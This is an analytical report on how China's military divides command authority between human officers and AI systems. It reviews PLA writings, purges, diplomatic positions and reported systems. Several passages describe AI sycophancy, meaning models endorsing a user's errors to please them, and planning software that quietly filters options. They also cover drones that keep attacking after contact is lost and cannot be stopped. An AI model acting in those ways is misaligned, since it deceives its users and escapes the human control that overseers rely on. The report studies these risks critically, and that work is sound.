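In an emergency, the commander may decide alone and report to the Party committee afterwards. Air University's *PLA Organization and Command Culture* describes this exception as narrow, because the committee remains the main source of plans and decisions even during combat and the commander must justify any urgent tactical decision later. A 2015 article in War on the Rocks describes a wider exception that also covers immediate operational decisions, at least in theory. It adds that shared command was untested in fast modern combat, which is still true.

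On either account, urgency matters more than the level of command. The exception exists because a committee can't meet in the time a missile takes to arrive. If six members speak for two minutes each, the meeting takes 12 minutes, and the missiles in the invented blockade took just over three to arrive.

It is less clear who may delegate to a machine. The destroyer's captain in the blockade had an hour to decide whether to switch missile defence to automatic. A real standing committee could meet in that hour and might well consider this a "major issue". The captain could then probably use the emergency exception to switch the system off again if an airliner appeared, and explain later. But the same exception might also let the captain give the software more freedom during an attack.

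Yuhan Lim points out that the definition of an emergency can be too vague. A captain who is unsure may wait for the commissar's agreement, especially if the commissar's opinion affects the captain's next promotion. T2COM (2025), a US Army command, also describes the PLA Army's commander and political officer as equals who must agree on major decisions. Critics complain that requiring agreement takes time and leaves no clear way to settle a disagreement. Lim replies that most military decisions aren't urgent, and that a second opinion can catch one person's mistakes.

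Shared command also complicates the PLA's argument for human control. Articles in PLA Daily argue that a person should make the final decision because a machine can't take responsibility for it. A committee can, but its members share that responsibility. If six officers approve a software-generated plan, each can assume that one of the others has checked it.

### Delegating to an officer and delegating to a machine

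Many armies delegate to officers through "mission command", in which a commander sets out the result and the reason for it, and the subordinate chooses how to achieve it. In *Mission Command in Networked Forces*, a study of US forces, Kikuchi (2024) explains that commander and subordinate need to trust each other, be competent, and understand the situation and the aim in the same way. Where trust is missing, commanders tend to write detailed orders instead. Kikuchi also cites the historian Martin van Creveld, who argued that centralising decisions reduces uncertainty at the top but increases it at the bottom.

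The Party has another reason to be careful, because an officer who commands troops could disobey it or even turn on it. It manages this risk with promotions, political education, commissars and discipline inspectors. These all work on people who have careers and beliefs and can fear punishment.

A missile battery's software can't take bribes for promotions or join a general's faction, so in that respect it poses less risk to the Party than an officer does. But the Party still has to trust the people who write, update and guard it. A disloyal brigade commander controls one brigade, while someone who tampers with an update could affect every brigade that installs it. The Party can punish that person if it identifies them, but the threat of punishment has no effect on the software itself.

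Delegation to an officer also relies on unwritten knowledge. A captain who has spent 20 years in the navy knows that China's leaders don't want to sink a neutral country's ship by accident, even if the day's orders don't mention it. A modern AI model may contain this knowledge too, but a commander has had less chance to learn when it will affect what the model does. An officer can also hesitate over an order that looks like a mistake. A machine that never hesitates may appeal to a leader who fears a coup, but it would also carry out that leader's mistaken orders.

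Mayer suggests that the Party's demand for political reliability could put ideological filters into an AI system's training data or outputs. This is speculation, but such filters could make software worse at its job. It would be dangerous, for example, if a planning system were trained to omit warnings that a landing the leadership wants would probably fail.

### Jaehwan Lim's count

The most systematic evidence on what the PLA publishes about commanders and AI comes from *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (2026) by Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University. Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or Party control.

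He then searched the full text for combinations of keywords and nearby phrases. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander rather than a machine. Typical phrases were "the commander decides" and "human-in-the-loop". The count rose from 45 articles in 2018 to 153 in 2025, but the newspaper also wrote much more about AI in that period.

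| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or uncrewed systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6 times |
| Affirm the human commander's final authority | 45 | 153 | 3.4 times |
| Second row as a share of the first | 4.7% | 6.1% | 1.3 times |

The share grew, but far less than the raw count. If it had stayed at its 2018 level, the newspaper would have printed about 117 such articles in 2025. So about 72 of the 108 extra articles reflect the general growth in AI coverage, and only 36 reflect a greater tendency to affirm human authority.

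A fairer comparison is with articles that link AI to command, since a report on a new drone has little reason to discuss who makes the final decision. Jaehwan Lim says the number of these articles "roughly tripled". Affirmations of human authority grew 3.4 times, so they became only slightly more common relative to these articles, if at all. The count is better evidence that the newspaper maintained its position as AI coverage boomed than that it became more insistent. That still supports much of Lim's argument, which depends on the PLA never having dropped the position in public.

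He acknowledges that he did not sort the articles by hand, so the counts show how often the newspaper uses certain framings and don't amount to a close reading of each article. Some errors seem likely in both directions. An article that merely lists "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" might be counted as an affirmation, and one that makes the argument in unusual words might be missed. He also accepts that an official newspaper can't reveal what officers privately believe, and he treats the count as evidence of the institution's commitment but not of its sincerity.

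In a smaller study, *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reviewed over 370 PLA Daily articles and found that they promised large advantages from AI but also acknowledged malfunctions, biased data, ethical problems and enemy manipulation.

Jaehwan Lim also compared the reasons that articles give for human command. Articles that used operational language about battle and the chain of command outnumbered those that invoked Party control by well over 20 to one. He warns against reading too much into this, because professional and political authority overlap in the PLA, and defending the commander's role can also be a way to protect the officer corps from political interference.

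### The purges

On 24 January 2026, China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. The national legislature dismissed both from their state posts on 28 August, as Caixin's *China Removes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli From Top Military Posts* (2026) reported. On 21 September the Party leadership expelled them from the Party and the military, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026).

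The state news agency said the cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money", according to CNA's *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party* (2026). *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars* (2026) notes that official explanations also accused the two men of undermining the chairman responsibility system, the rule that gives Xi the final say. CSIS's *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* counts these two among six current or former CMC members whom Xi has purged since about 2023.

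Jaehwan Lim calls Zhang and Liu the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Zhang Shengmin, the only general left on the CMC, made his career in discipline inspection and has never commanded troops in the field. Lim finds it contradictory that the PLA's newspaper keeps calling experienced commanders irreplaceable while the leadership removes them. He interprets the purges as a sign that Xi distrusts his commanders, and the investment in AI as a sign of hope that machines can make up for what the PLA lost in the purges.

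The contradiction is real but narrower than he suggests. By his own account, PLA Daily defends human command mainly by arguing that only a person can bear responsibility for war. A newly promoted general can bear that responsibility as well as Zhang Youxia could. The purges do more to weaken the other argument for human command, that experienced people judge better than machines. They weaken it most at the strategic level, where PLA writers most want human judgement.

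The damage may also be temporary, according to Joel Wuthnow, a scholar of the PLA whose view Jaehwan Lim reports. Wuthnow worries more about the late 2020s, when better-qualified commanders may lack the standing to contradict Xi if he is too optimistic about a war.

Jaehwan Lim, writing in August, argued that Xi could refill the CMC at a single meeting of the Party's Central Committee but seemed willing to leave seats empty. The Central Committee met in October and promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo but added nobody to the CMC, as ABC News reported. This fits Lim's argument, but Xi may simply be waiting for the commission's five-year term to end in autumn 2027. A new commission is expected then, according to an Associated Press report carried by NPR (2026).

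### Frightened officers and false data

The purges could also make planning software less reliable. Jaehwan Lim argues that officers who have watched their superiors disappear will report what the leadership wants to hear, and that the software will then use their false reports. In an invented example, four brigades have 50 missile launchers each and report that 90% are ready, when the true figure is 70%. The software plans a strike with 180 launchers, but only 140 can fire. A general who knew the brigade commanders might have guessed which of them were exaggerating.

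The leadership knows that false reporting happens. The CMC's disciplinary regulations from the end of 2025 warn against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results". PLA Daily often discusses bad data. Jaehwan Lim found some 340 articles that linked AI to data quality and related problems. The yearly count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, with another 71 articles in the first half of 2026. None connected political pressure on officers to corrupted data for military AI. Lim can't tell whether PLA experts haven't noticed the connection or can't publish it, but his argument doesn't depend on which is true.

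False reporting is a large danger for campaign planning, because planning software uses readiness reports, supply records and personnel files that depend on officers' honesty. It is a small danger for missile defence, where software reads radar signals or satellite images. Most PLA writers want AI only to advise on planning, but a commander's authority over the final choice is little protection if the commander's staff rely on the same reports.

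### Three expectations

Analysts disagree about how the Party's wish for control will affect the use of AI in command. They have three main expectations.

**AI could give the centre more control.** Mayer reads the National Defense University's 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* as presenting AI as a way to speed up centralised decisions, and he thinks AI could let senior leaders monitor operations in detail. His short commentary doesn't quote the textbook on this point, so it is thin evidence. RAND researchers Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues make a stronger case from Chinese military writings. Their *How Chinese Military Decisions About Adopting Mission Command Could Affect a Future...* (2026) describes "skip-echelon command", in which senior commanders bypass the headquarters between themselves and a unit. The researchers expect more of it if the leadership keeps tight central command,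 according to Military Times' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025).

Better communications make it easier for senior commanders to run individual tactical actions, as Kikuchi found in the American case. AI could make it easier still, because a general can't read reports from 200 units, but software can summarise them and pick out the three that need attention. In December 2026, Sun Ailong and Li Chaofan warned senior commanders not to run individual tactical actions, which suggests that the temptation already worries some people in the PLA.

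**The leadership may use AI to compensate for officers it distrusts.** Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul argued in *Foreign Affairs* in March 2026 that the leadership may turn to decision-support systems because it considers the officer corps "weak and inexperienced". According to Jaehwan Lim's summary, their article is based on thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, thinks that continued corruption among senior officers could prompt the leadership to seek AI-enabled command as a way round potential disloyalty.

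Kania describes the "five incapables" (五个不会), the leadership's criticism, dating from about 2015, that some commanders cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy troops or deal with surprises. The PLA responded with a surge of tougher training and exercises, which suggests that it wanted to improve its commanders rather than replace them.

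The main weakness of this expectation is that procurement requests show what the PLA wants to buy but not why. An army that fully trusted its officers would still want software to sort its intelligence. Jaehwan Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI, although the CMC's own newspaper would be unlikely to say that the leadership distrusts its generals. Nouwens also considers AI-enabled battlefield command a distant prospect, partly because of political risk and a shortage of trustworthy data.

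**Party control will limit delegation to machines.** Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues find that some PLA researchers want mission command because they think future war will overload central headquarters. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues expect the PLA to adopt mission command unevenly and incompletely, because it conflicts with Beijing's preference for political control. If the Party is reluctant to give more freedom to a trained and politically vetted colonel, it may be even more reluctant to give that freedom to software.

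There is some direct evidence for this at the highest level of command. Chen reported in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. The "virtual commander" in his article has supreme authority over simulated forces but is confined to a laboratory at the National Defense University's Joint Operations College. At lower levels, the case depends on the comparison with officers, which is imperfect because much of the Party's distrust concerns loyalty, and a drone has no loyalties. Kania also found the PLA relatively pragmatic, looking for arrangements that would work in battle rather than treating traditional human control as an absolute requirement.

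The evidence best supports the third expectation for strategic decisions, where the chairman's authority is set out in writing, and the first expectation for the levels just below. The second expectation is plausible as a motive, but nobody outside the leadership can confirm it.

The three are also more compatible than they look. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Military Times that PLA supporters of mission command would promise Beijing both decentralised execution and strong Party control "when it matters". Machines could suit this arrangement better than officers do. Xi and the CMC could set strict limits, software could apply them in every unit, and drones could act quickly within them without gaining any political power.

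The officers in between would lose the most authority. If the CMC can see every ship on a screen and software already assigns the targets, a theatre commander has fewer decisions left to make. Yet many PLA writers want to reserve this operational level for human judgement. A theatre commander could keep the formal right to approve every plan while the CMC sets the goals and limits and the software works out nearly everything else.

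## What do official commitments and known systems show about practice?

The Chinese government has publicly accepted human control of one military decision, the use of nuclear weapons. Its positions on other weapons are vaguer, and none is binding. The AI systems that the PLA has tested or displayed also provide evidence, but reports on them usually focus more on what the software can do than on who is in charge of it.

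### The nuclear understanding

When Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). China had not said this before, as The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) noted. The Chinese government's own summary of the meeting echoed the point, according to a report in Dawn.

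The understanding does not bind either country. It has no treaty text, inspections or penalties, and Biden left office two months later. Both sides also gave up very little by agreeing to it. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said neither government had been about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won't give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). He called human control "a good place to start".

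The understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. If warning software reported to China's leaders that 200 missiles would arrive in 12 minutes, and they ordered a nuclear strike in reply, a human would have made the decision even if no missiles were coming. The understanding also leaves out conventional strikes that could start a nuclear war. China's DF-26 missile can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, so an enemy might mistake a conventional launch that software had planned for a nuclear one.

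Below the nuclear level, Xi and Biden agreed only to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". That wording applies to every level of command, but it doesn't reserve any decision for a person.

### Positions at the UN and the military AI summits

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI calls on countries to keep the relevant weapon systems under human control and to make sure that people can suspend them at any time. China submitted the paper to a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The paper's advice would apply to a single drone as much as to a campaign, but it is addressed to all governments and is not an order to the PLA.

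In talks under the same treaty, China has supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons since 2018, though not on developing them. In a 2022 working paper it divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. It gave the unacceptable kind five features:

- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes in or controls them at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
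- They kill indiscriminately.
- They learn in ways that go beyond what people expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

If a weapon needs all five features to be unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing, because few armies would want a weapon that they can't switch off. The description of acceptable weapons is more demanding. It requires that a person can stop the machine, but not that a person approves each shot, so it would allow a missile battery with its operator on the loop. It would be much harder to reconcile with the drones that Zhang Long and colleagues described in PLA Daily, which keep attacking after they lose contact and so can't receive an order to stop. If the PLA fielded such drones, it would contradict what China's diplomats have proposed, but it would not break a treaty,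 because governments have not agreed one on autonomous weapons.

China endorsed the call to action at the first summit on responsible military AI, in The Hague in February 2023, but not the "blueprint for action" at the second, in Seoul in September 2024. At the third, in A Coruña in February 2026, neither China nor the United States signed the declaration. All three texts are voluntary, so China's refusals did not free the PLA from any rule. The refusals are also weak evidence that China opposes human control, since a government may reject a document because of its other contents or its sponsors. Only two months after the Seoul summit, Xi accepted a statement on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

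### Statements from 2026

At a Politburo study session in July 2026, Xi called for wider military use of autonomous technology and AI, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (2026). Because Xi chairs the CMC, his call carries far more weight than an officer's article. But a call to use more AI doesn't establish which decisions need human approval.

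The same report describes two articles in *China Military Science*, a leading Chinese defence journal. Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wanted algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. A group from his university and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) wanted algorithms to help commanders process information and develop their plans. Zhu's wording goes further, since an automated decision can be made without a person. It would be consistent with "human-led, machine-assisted" only if he meant routine decisions within limits set by a commander.

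China has also warned the United States against letting AI "determine life and death" on the battlefield, according to a South China Morning Post headline from spring 2026. The headline appears in a mailing-list post by Loosley (2026), *China's military mouthpiece said AI-driven warfare was at a "turning point"*, which also includes a story about a Chinese commentary that considered it "inevitable" and necessary for the PLA to embrace AI. The two positions are compatible, but the warning does not limit China's own forces.

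### The virtual commander

PLA researchers have put software in place of the human commander of a whole joint campaign, but only in war games. Jia, Ming and Ge (2025) describe the program in *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*. The work became public in May 2024, as Chen reported, and the journal issue is dated February 2025.

The PLA wants to test its war plans by running them many times, but its few senior commanders are busy. Casawi's *World's first AI military commander developed and confined in a Chinese lab*, an unsigned article that closely follows Chen's, gives this as the reason for building a program to stand in for them. The program lets researchers repeat a campaign as often as they like with no human in the loop.

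Jia and colleagues based the program on a theory of how experienced people decide under pressure. The program searches its memory for similar situations and quickly forms a good enough plan without comparing every possible one. To imitate human forgetting, the team limited the program's memory so that it discards some knowledge when the memory is full. Its default character is a calm, seasoned strategist, but researchers can change this. Casawi contrasts two Chinese generals: Peng Dehuai, who took risks in the Korean War, and Lin Biao, who avoided them.

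The character chosen for the virtual commander could affect real decisions. Suppose planners simulate two landing plans 1,000 times each. With a bold virtual commander, Plan A succeeds 700 times and Plan B 550 times. With a cautious one, Plan A succeeds only 400 times, while Plan B still succeeds 550 times. Whoever sets the virtual commander's character would then largely decide which plan the real commander sees as better.

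Jia and colleagues present their framework as a feasible solution. Their summary mentions no contest against human generals, so the program's "supreme" authority refers to its role in the game, not its skill. The software made the final decisions inside the simulation but commanded no real forces. The project shows that PLA researchers will let a machine take every step of an operational decision when mistakes have no real consequences, but it can't show whether the PLA follows its own formula in real operations.

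The program also simplifies Chinese command. According to Casawi, the team called the highest-level commander the "sole core decision-making entity", but a real theatre commander shares major decisions with a Party committee.

Chen traces China's ban on AI leading the armed forces to the principle that "the Party commands the gun", under which only the CMC can mobilise the PLA. This rules out an AI starting a war, but it is much less clear whether it would stop a theatre commander from letting software assign patrols. Chen also says that front-line drones and robot dogs are gaining more freedom to move and fire while people keep command at headquarters. That is close to the division by level that many PLA writers want, but it is a journalist's general remark, not evidence about a particular weapon.

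### The assistant that was "43% faster"

The best-known system of 2026 has a much smaller role. A team led by Bo Huang at NUDT built an assistant for battalion commanders, who work at the tactical level, and published a paper on it on 12 March. CW Pakistan's *China Deploys Battlefield AI Command System That Outperforms Human Commanders* (2026) describes a large language model connected to live battlefield data. The model ranks incoming reports by importance and identifies what the commander still doesn't know. These are staff officer tasks, mostly in sensing and assessing.

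The team tested it in a simulated beach landing with five military experts who had served an average of 12 years and had studied amphibious warfare. Accounts of the result differ on whether the AI or the commanders made the decisions, which matters for authority. CW Pakistan's headline says the AI beat human commanders by 43% in decision speed, but the article says the system let the command team act 43% faster than before. The Defense Post's *China Says AI Outperformed Human Commanders With 90% Accuracy in Simulation* also says the AI itself decided faster than experienced commanders.

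A contest between the software and the experts would test whether the software can replace commanders, while a comparison of teams with and without it would test whether it can assist them. The second version fits the system's job better, because a tool that sorts reports has not chosen a plan. It would also make the headline wrong, because people would have made the faster decisions.

Even the figure "43% faster" is ambiguous. If a decision used to take ten minutes, it could now take 5.7 minutes (43% less time) or about seven minutes (43% more decisions per hour).

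The other well-known result is accuracy of more than 90%. CW Pakistan describes this as recalling vital data while the enemy was jamming communications, and The Defense Post describes it as identifying relevant information. Neither measures whether the decisions were good. A system that recalled 18 of 20 vital reports during a landing would score 90%, but one of the two it missed might be about a minefield.

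Most accounts suggest that the commander kept the final decision. The Defense Post describes the system as meant to assist commanders, and 1001rss' *China deploys new battlefield AI in command tent. It outsmarts everyone* reproduces the opening of a report that places the agent "beside" them. MyTech Myanmar's *China's military AI beats human commanders with 43% faster decisions* describes the system as making "strategic decisions" itself, but the source is weak, and the system works for a battalion, which is a tactical unit.

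It is also uncertain how widely the PLA uses the assistant. CW Pakistan reports that the team has built it into a command platform and calls this deployment in its headline, while The Defense Post describes a system being tested. A test with five experts and one simulated landing is too small to show how the assistant would perform in a war.

### Systems in exercises

An air force planning system offers better evidence of practice, because the PLA has used it with real units. Łysoń's *Chiny przyspieszyły najtrudniejszą część wojny* (2026) describes it from material shown on the state broadcaster CCTV. A team under Senior Colonel Deng Jianping designed it for air operations with hundreds of targets and dozens of formations. It ranks the targets, divides them among units, helps choose weapons and schedules the waves of attack. It passed a test with live missiles and guided bombs, and later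 supported an exercise with more than 100 tactical units.

Łysoń reports that a person remains responsible for the decision, and he found no sign that the system can approve a target or permit the use of weapons. But the people in charge would struggle to examine everything they approve, since spending one minute on each of 300 targets would take five hours. Deng said the hardest part was turning the logic of a battle into something a computer can calculate, and a small error in that logic can spread through the whole operation. It isn't publicly known how often officers correct the system's plans.

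In a Rocket Force exercise, people made quick tactical decisions too. Zhang, Li and Mao watched a brigade train in a simulator that it had upgraded with AI, as they report in *用好AI为战斗力赋能，"虚拟战场"越来越接近实战* (2026). When an unidentified aircraft approached at a height of 1,000 metres, the commander on the spot judged it a serious threat, ordered the unit to its highest state of readiness and had the aircraft jammed. The jamming failed, and when the drone came within a kilometre, the system corrected the weapon's aim for wind, humidity and the target's movement.

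The human made the judgements and the machine did the calculations, in line with the "human-led, machine-assisted" formula. But this was a training story in the PLA's own newspaper, so it is better evidence of how the PLA wants command to look than of what would happen in a real attack. AI also controlled the opposing force in the simulator and analysed which teams had reacted slowly, which trainers used to judge partly from their own impressions.

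The division of authority is less clear in a system from Norinco, a state-owned arms company. *New Products Show China's Quest to Automate Battle* (Singer and Graham, 2025) reports that in a PLA exercise, the system used drone data to model the battlefield, track targets, draw up strike plans, send out firing information and carry out follow-up strikes. Software with these functions could strike without human approval, or it could equally wait for an officer to approve each plan.

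### What the PLA asks companies to build

The PLA's purchase requests show what it wants from AI across many more projects. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024.

The PLA's requests cover decision support at every level of command, from strategy to single fights. Some systems would inform strategic decisions by using news and social media to predict political tensions and unrest. At least one would help operational commanders plan their response to major events. Another would control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

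In American practice, targeting has six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing the weapon and timing, engaging it, and assessing the damage. Most of the targeting requests were about the first three steps, and a few were about the last. Few or none seem to have been for software to choose the weapon or engage the target, the steps where authority matters most.

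This does not show that the PLA keeps those steps for people. Probasco and colleagues had no classified documents and found no requests for major weapons systems, where one would expect to find software that fires weapons. Many of the projects were small, and most had short deadlines, often three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. The researchers also did not count requests by task, because many were too vague or covered several tasks.

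### Authority is a separate question from capability

| System | Level | What the machine did | Who had the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual commander | Operational | Commanded a simulated campaign | The software, in war games only |
| NUDT assistant | Tactical | Ranked reports and found gaps in them | Probably the battalion commander |
| Air force planning system | Operational | Ranked targets, assigned and timed attacks | A person, according to Łysoń |
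| Rocket Force simulator | Tactical | Corrected the aim and played the enemy | The commander on the spot |
| Norinco strike system | Tactical | Tracked targets, planned and carried out strikes | Unclear |

The evidence fits "human-led, machine-assisted" fairly well, at least in the cases where someone has reported who made the decision. But it is selective, because the PLA and Chinese state media chose to publicise much of it. Nouwens finds that outsiders lack the reliable information needed to measure how far the PLA has built AI into its current forces.

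More capable software does not necessarily have more authority. Many navies, including China's, have guns that use decades-old technology to detect and shoot at incoming missiles automatically. These guns can't plan anything, but they have the authority to fire once their crews switch them to automatic. The air force planning system can organise an attack on hundreds of targets but apparently has no authority to launch any of it. A 2025 PLA Daily article cited by Jaehwan Lim makes the related point that AI cannot settle how an army allocates command authority.

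To judge how much authority a system has, an outsider would need to know what happens when the officer in charge does nothing. A planning system might leave its orders on the screen, or it might send them after 60 seconds. The PLA could switch between the two by changing a setting, without buying anything new or making the software faster.

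## Does a division by command level hold up?

An army that gives tactical decisions to machines and keeps the rest for people assumes that a decision's level is a guide to how much harm a mistake could do and how long people have to prevent it. There are four objections to this assumption, and PLA writers have raised some version of each. Tactical acts can have strategic effects, pressure to decide quickly can spread to higher headquarters, software can shape choices that people formally make, and fear of a rival can push both sides to delegate more to machines.

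### When a tactical act has strategic effects

In PLA Daily on 7 May 2020, Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned that human supervision might weaken from tactics up to strategy. They also worried about uncrewed submarines and aircraft that run on their own algorithms. In their view, such craft blur the line between scouting and striking, so an opponent could mistake one for a direct attack, and a crisis could start even if the craft never fired.

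A machine that does fire first is more dangerous still. Suppose a navy keeps 200 autonomous patrol boats at sea during a 60-day crisis, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of wrongly opening fire. The fleet spends 12,000 boat-days at sea, so if the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful shot is about 70%, even though a single boat would average about 27 years between mistakes. The real risk could be higher than peacetime tests suggest, because Xu and Yang expect accidents to increase when several sides' AI systems meet in the same battle.

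Supporters of the division can reply that whether to fire first is a strategic decision, even if a patrol boat carries it out. The CMC would forbid firing first, and the boats could make their own tactical decisions only within that ban. Having a person decide when to fire doesn't reliably prevent attacks on the wrong target either. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people.

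This reply is good for acts that leaders can name in advance, but weaker for acts whose meaning depends on how the other side sees them, such as following a submarine or passing close to a warship. To ban everything that a nervous opponent might misread, the CMC would have to keep its boats in port.

### When haste spreads upwards

The argument from speed is mostly about single engagements, but its reasoning also applies to headquarters, because a theatre headquarters goes through the same decision cycle as a missile battery, only more slowly. Tang Jiaming, in a PLA Daily article quoted by The Strategist, applied that reasoning to combat operations in general.

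Faster units also make more work for the headquarters above them. Suppose a headquarters can properly consider 12 questions an hour, or one every five minutes, and its units send it ten. If machines make the units five times faster, the units might send 50 an hour, leaving the staff 72 seconds for each. The headquarters could let software answer some of the questions, or tell the units to ask less often. Either way, machines would gain authority over operational decisions, perhaps without anyone intending it.

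Zhu Yelei and Cai Chao partly answer this by proposing that commanders control a battle's key actions to shape its tempo. A commander could attack in waves, for example, and use the hour between them to deal with questions from below. This works best for the side with the initiative, because a headquarters whose airfields are under missile attack can't schedule a pause. But much operational work, such as assigning next week's patrol areas, isn't urgent even then, so this objection applies to only some of the decisions that PLA writers want to keep for people.

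Faster technology might also shift authority in the opposite direction. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, warns that it could centralise command at the political or strategic level and encourage leaders to bypass their staff. Those leaders might then start a pre-emptive war they don't need to fight, simply because they can. Xu and Yang instead feared pre-emption because each side would have less time to respond to an attack. Keeping the strategic decision with a person removes neither danger, because that person could still be tempted to strike first or afraid of being attacked.

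### When software writes the options

Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng describe a system that assesses whether reports are reliable and timely, blocks what it classifies as redundant, and gives the commander a ranked product instead of raw data. They present this as a benefit, and it often would be for a commander with thousands of reports, but the commander doesn't see what the system removed.

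Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, describe the same problem in US forces. They argue that ranking, framing and narrowing information limits a person's independent judgement before the person makes any choice. Users also tend to question a system less when it performs well. They add that the data systems behind a decision may also supply the evidence of its results. A commander could then be relying on the software that recommended a plan to judge whether the plan worked.

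The software may also give commanders the answers they want to hear, a tendency that AI researchers call sycophancy. A PLA Daily article of 9 June 2026 warned that AI models may endorse obvious errors to suit a user's preferences, distort assessments and ignore alternatives (reported in Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). The article predicted that this would make both tactical and strategic miscalculation more likely, which is a problem for a division that relies on human judgement at the strategic level.

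An invented example shows how flattery weakens a second opinion. Suppose that a commander's plan is equally likely to be sound or unsound:

- An honest program endorses 90% of sound plans and 30% of unsound ones. Its approval raises the chance that the plan is sound from 50% to 75%.
- A flattering program endorses 95% of sound plans and 80% of unsound ones. Its approval raises the chance to only about 54%.

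The commander gets the same reassuring answer in both cases and may not know which program gave it.

China's politics could make this worse. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) describes how subordinates already filter intelligence to suit the leadership. A leader might then get the same mistaken view from both staff and software, and treat each as independent confirmation of the other.

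China's defence ministry has also objected to AI having too much influence. On 11 March 2026 its spokesman, Jiang Bin, criticised unrestricted military use of AI in *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控* (2026), a statement whose title calls for human primacy. He objected to letting AI "excessively influence" decisions about war and to giving algorithms power over life and death. Limiting AI's influence is a stricter standard than requiring a person to make the final decision, but he was criticising the United States, not setting a limit for the PLA.

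Human staffs also filter information and flatter their commanders, and software is in some ways easier to check. An officer can ask a program the same question twice, once with the commander's opinion and once with the opposite opinion, and see whether the assessment changes. Jonathan Kwik examines the problem in *Digital Yes-Men* (2025) and proposes better design and better user training, according to the Asser Institute, the Dutch research institute where he works.

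A headquarters could also have some officers write a plan before they see the machine's. Strategic and operational decisions often allow time for this. The objection is therefore a reason for people to do more than choose from a list, not a reason for them to give up those decisions. The extra work would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

### Does final approval come too late?

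Annett and Giordano take this argument further in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), an essay on US forces. They call it "obvious" but "wrong" to think that requiring human approval for lethal force keeps people in control. By the time the software requests approval for a strike, it may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets.

Suppose planning software moves a submarine close to an enemy port on Monday to give it the best shot. On Thursday the software recommends firing at once, before the enemy finds the submarine. The officer can refuse, but that is now much more dangerous than refusing the move would have been on Monday.

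Requiring approval at every step would solve this problem but lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Annett and Giordano would instead build the commander's intent into the software as limits and priorities that apply throughout the operation. They sketch the idea mathematically by sorting a system's behaviour according to how quickly it changes, or its frequency *f*. Slow components include the mission's aim and policy limits, and fast ones include reactions to sudden threats. If the weighting works by multiplication, the relationship is:

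S(*f*) = W(*f*) × A(*f*)

Here A(*f*) is the system's own tendency to behave in a certain way, W(*f*) is the weight that its designers and commanders give that behaviour, and S(*f*) is what it actually does. Near neutral shipping, for example, commanders might give fast reactions a weight of 0.25, which would reduce a tendency of 0.8 to 0.2. A rule against firing first needs a weight of zero or a separate hard limit, because a system with a tendency of 0.2 to open fire could still do so.

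This is more a sketch than a working design. Annett and Giordano report no test of it, and the caption to their diagram uses S(*f*) to mean supervisory constraints rather than the resulting behaviour.

Their remedy resembles the scheme Zhang Long and colleagues proposed in PLA Daily, in which software turns a commander's intent into tasks and firm limits. It fits less well with Sun and Li's picture of a person as the last "gate", because Annett and Giordano think much of the decision has been made by then. But the officer in the submarine example can still prevent the attack, so late approval has some value. Annett and Giordano seem to accept this, since the second part of *Losing the Loop* calls for mandatory human checkpoints where an operation might escalate, along with decision logs that people can audit.

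Intent built into a machine, like any preset limit, can't account for what nobody foresaw. A final human check could also make up for this weakness, because an officer who sees the actual target may notice something unexpected.

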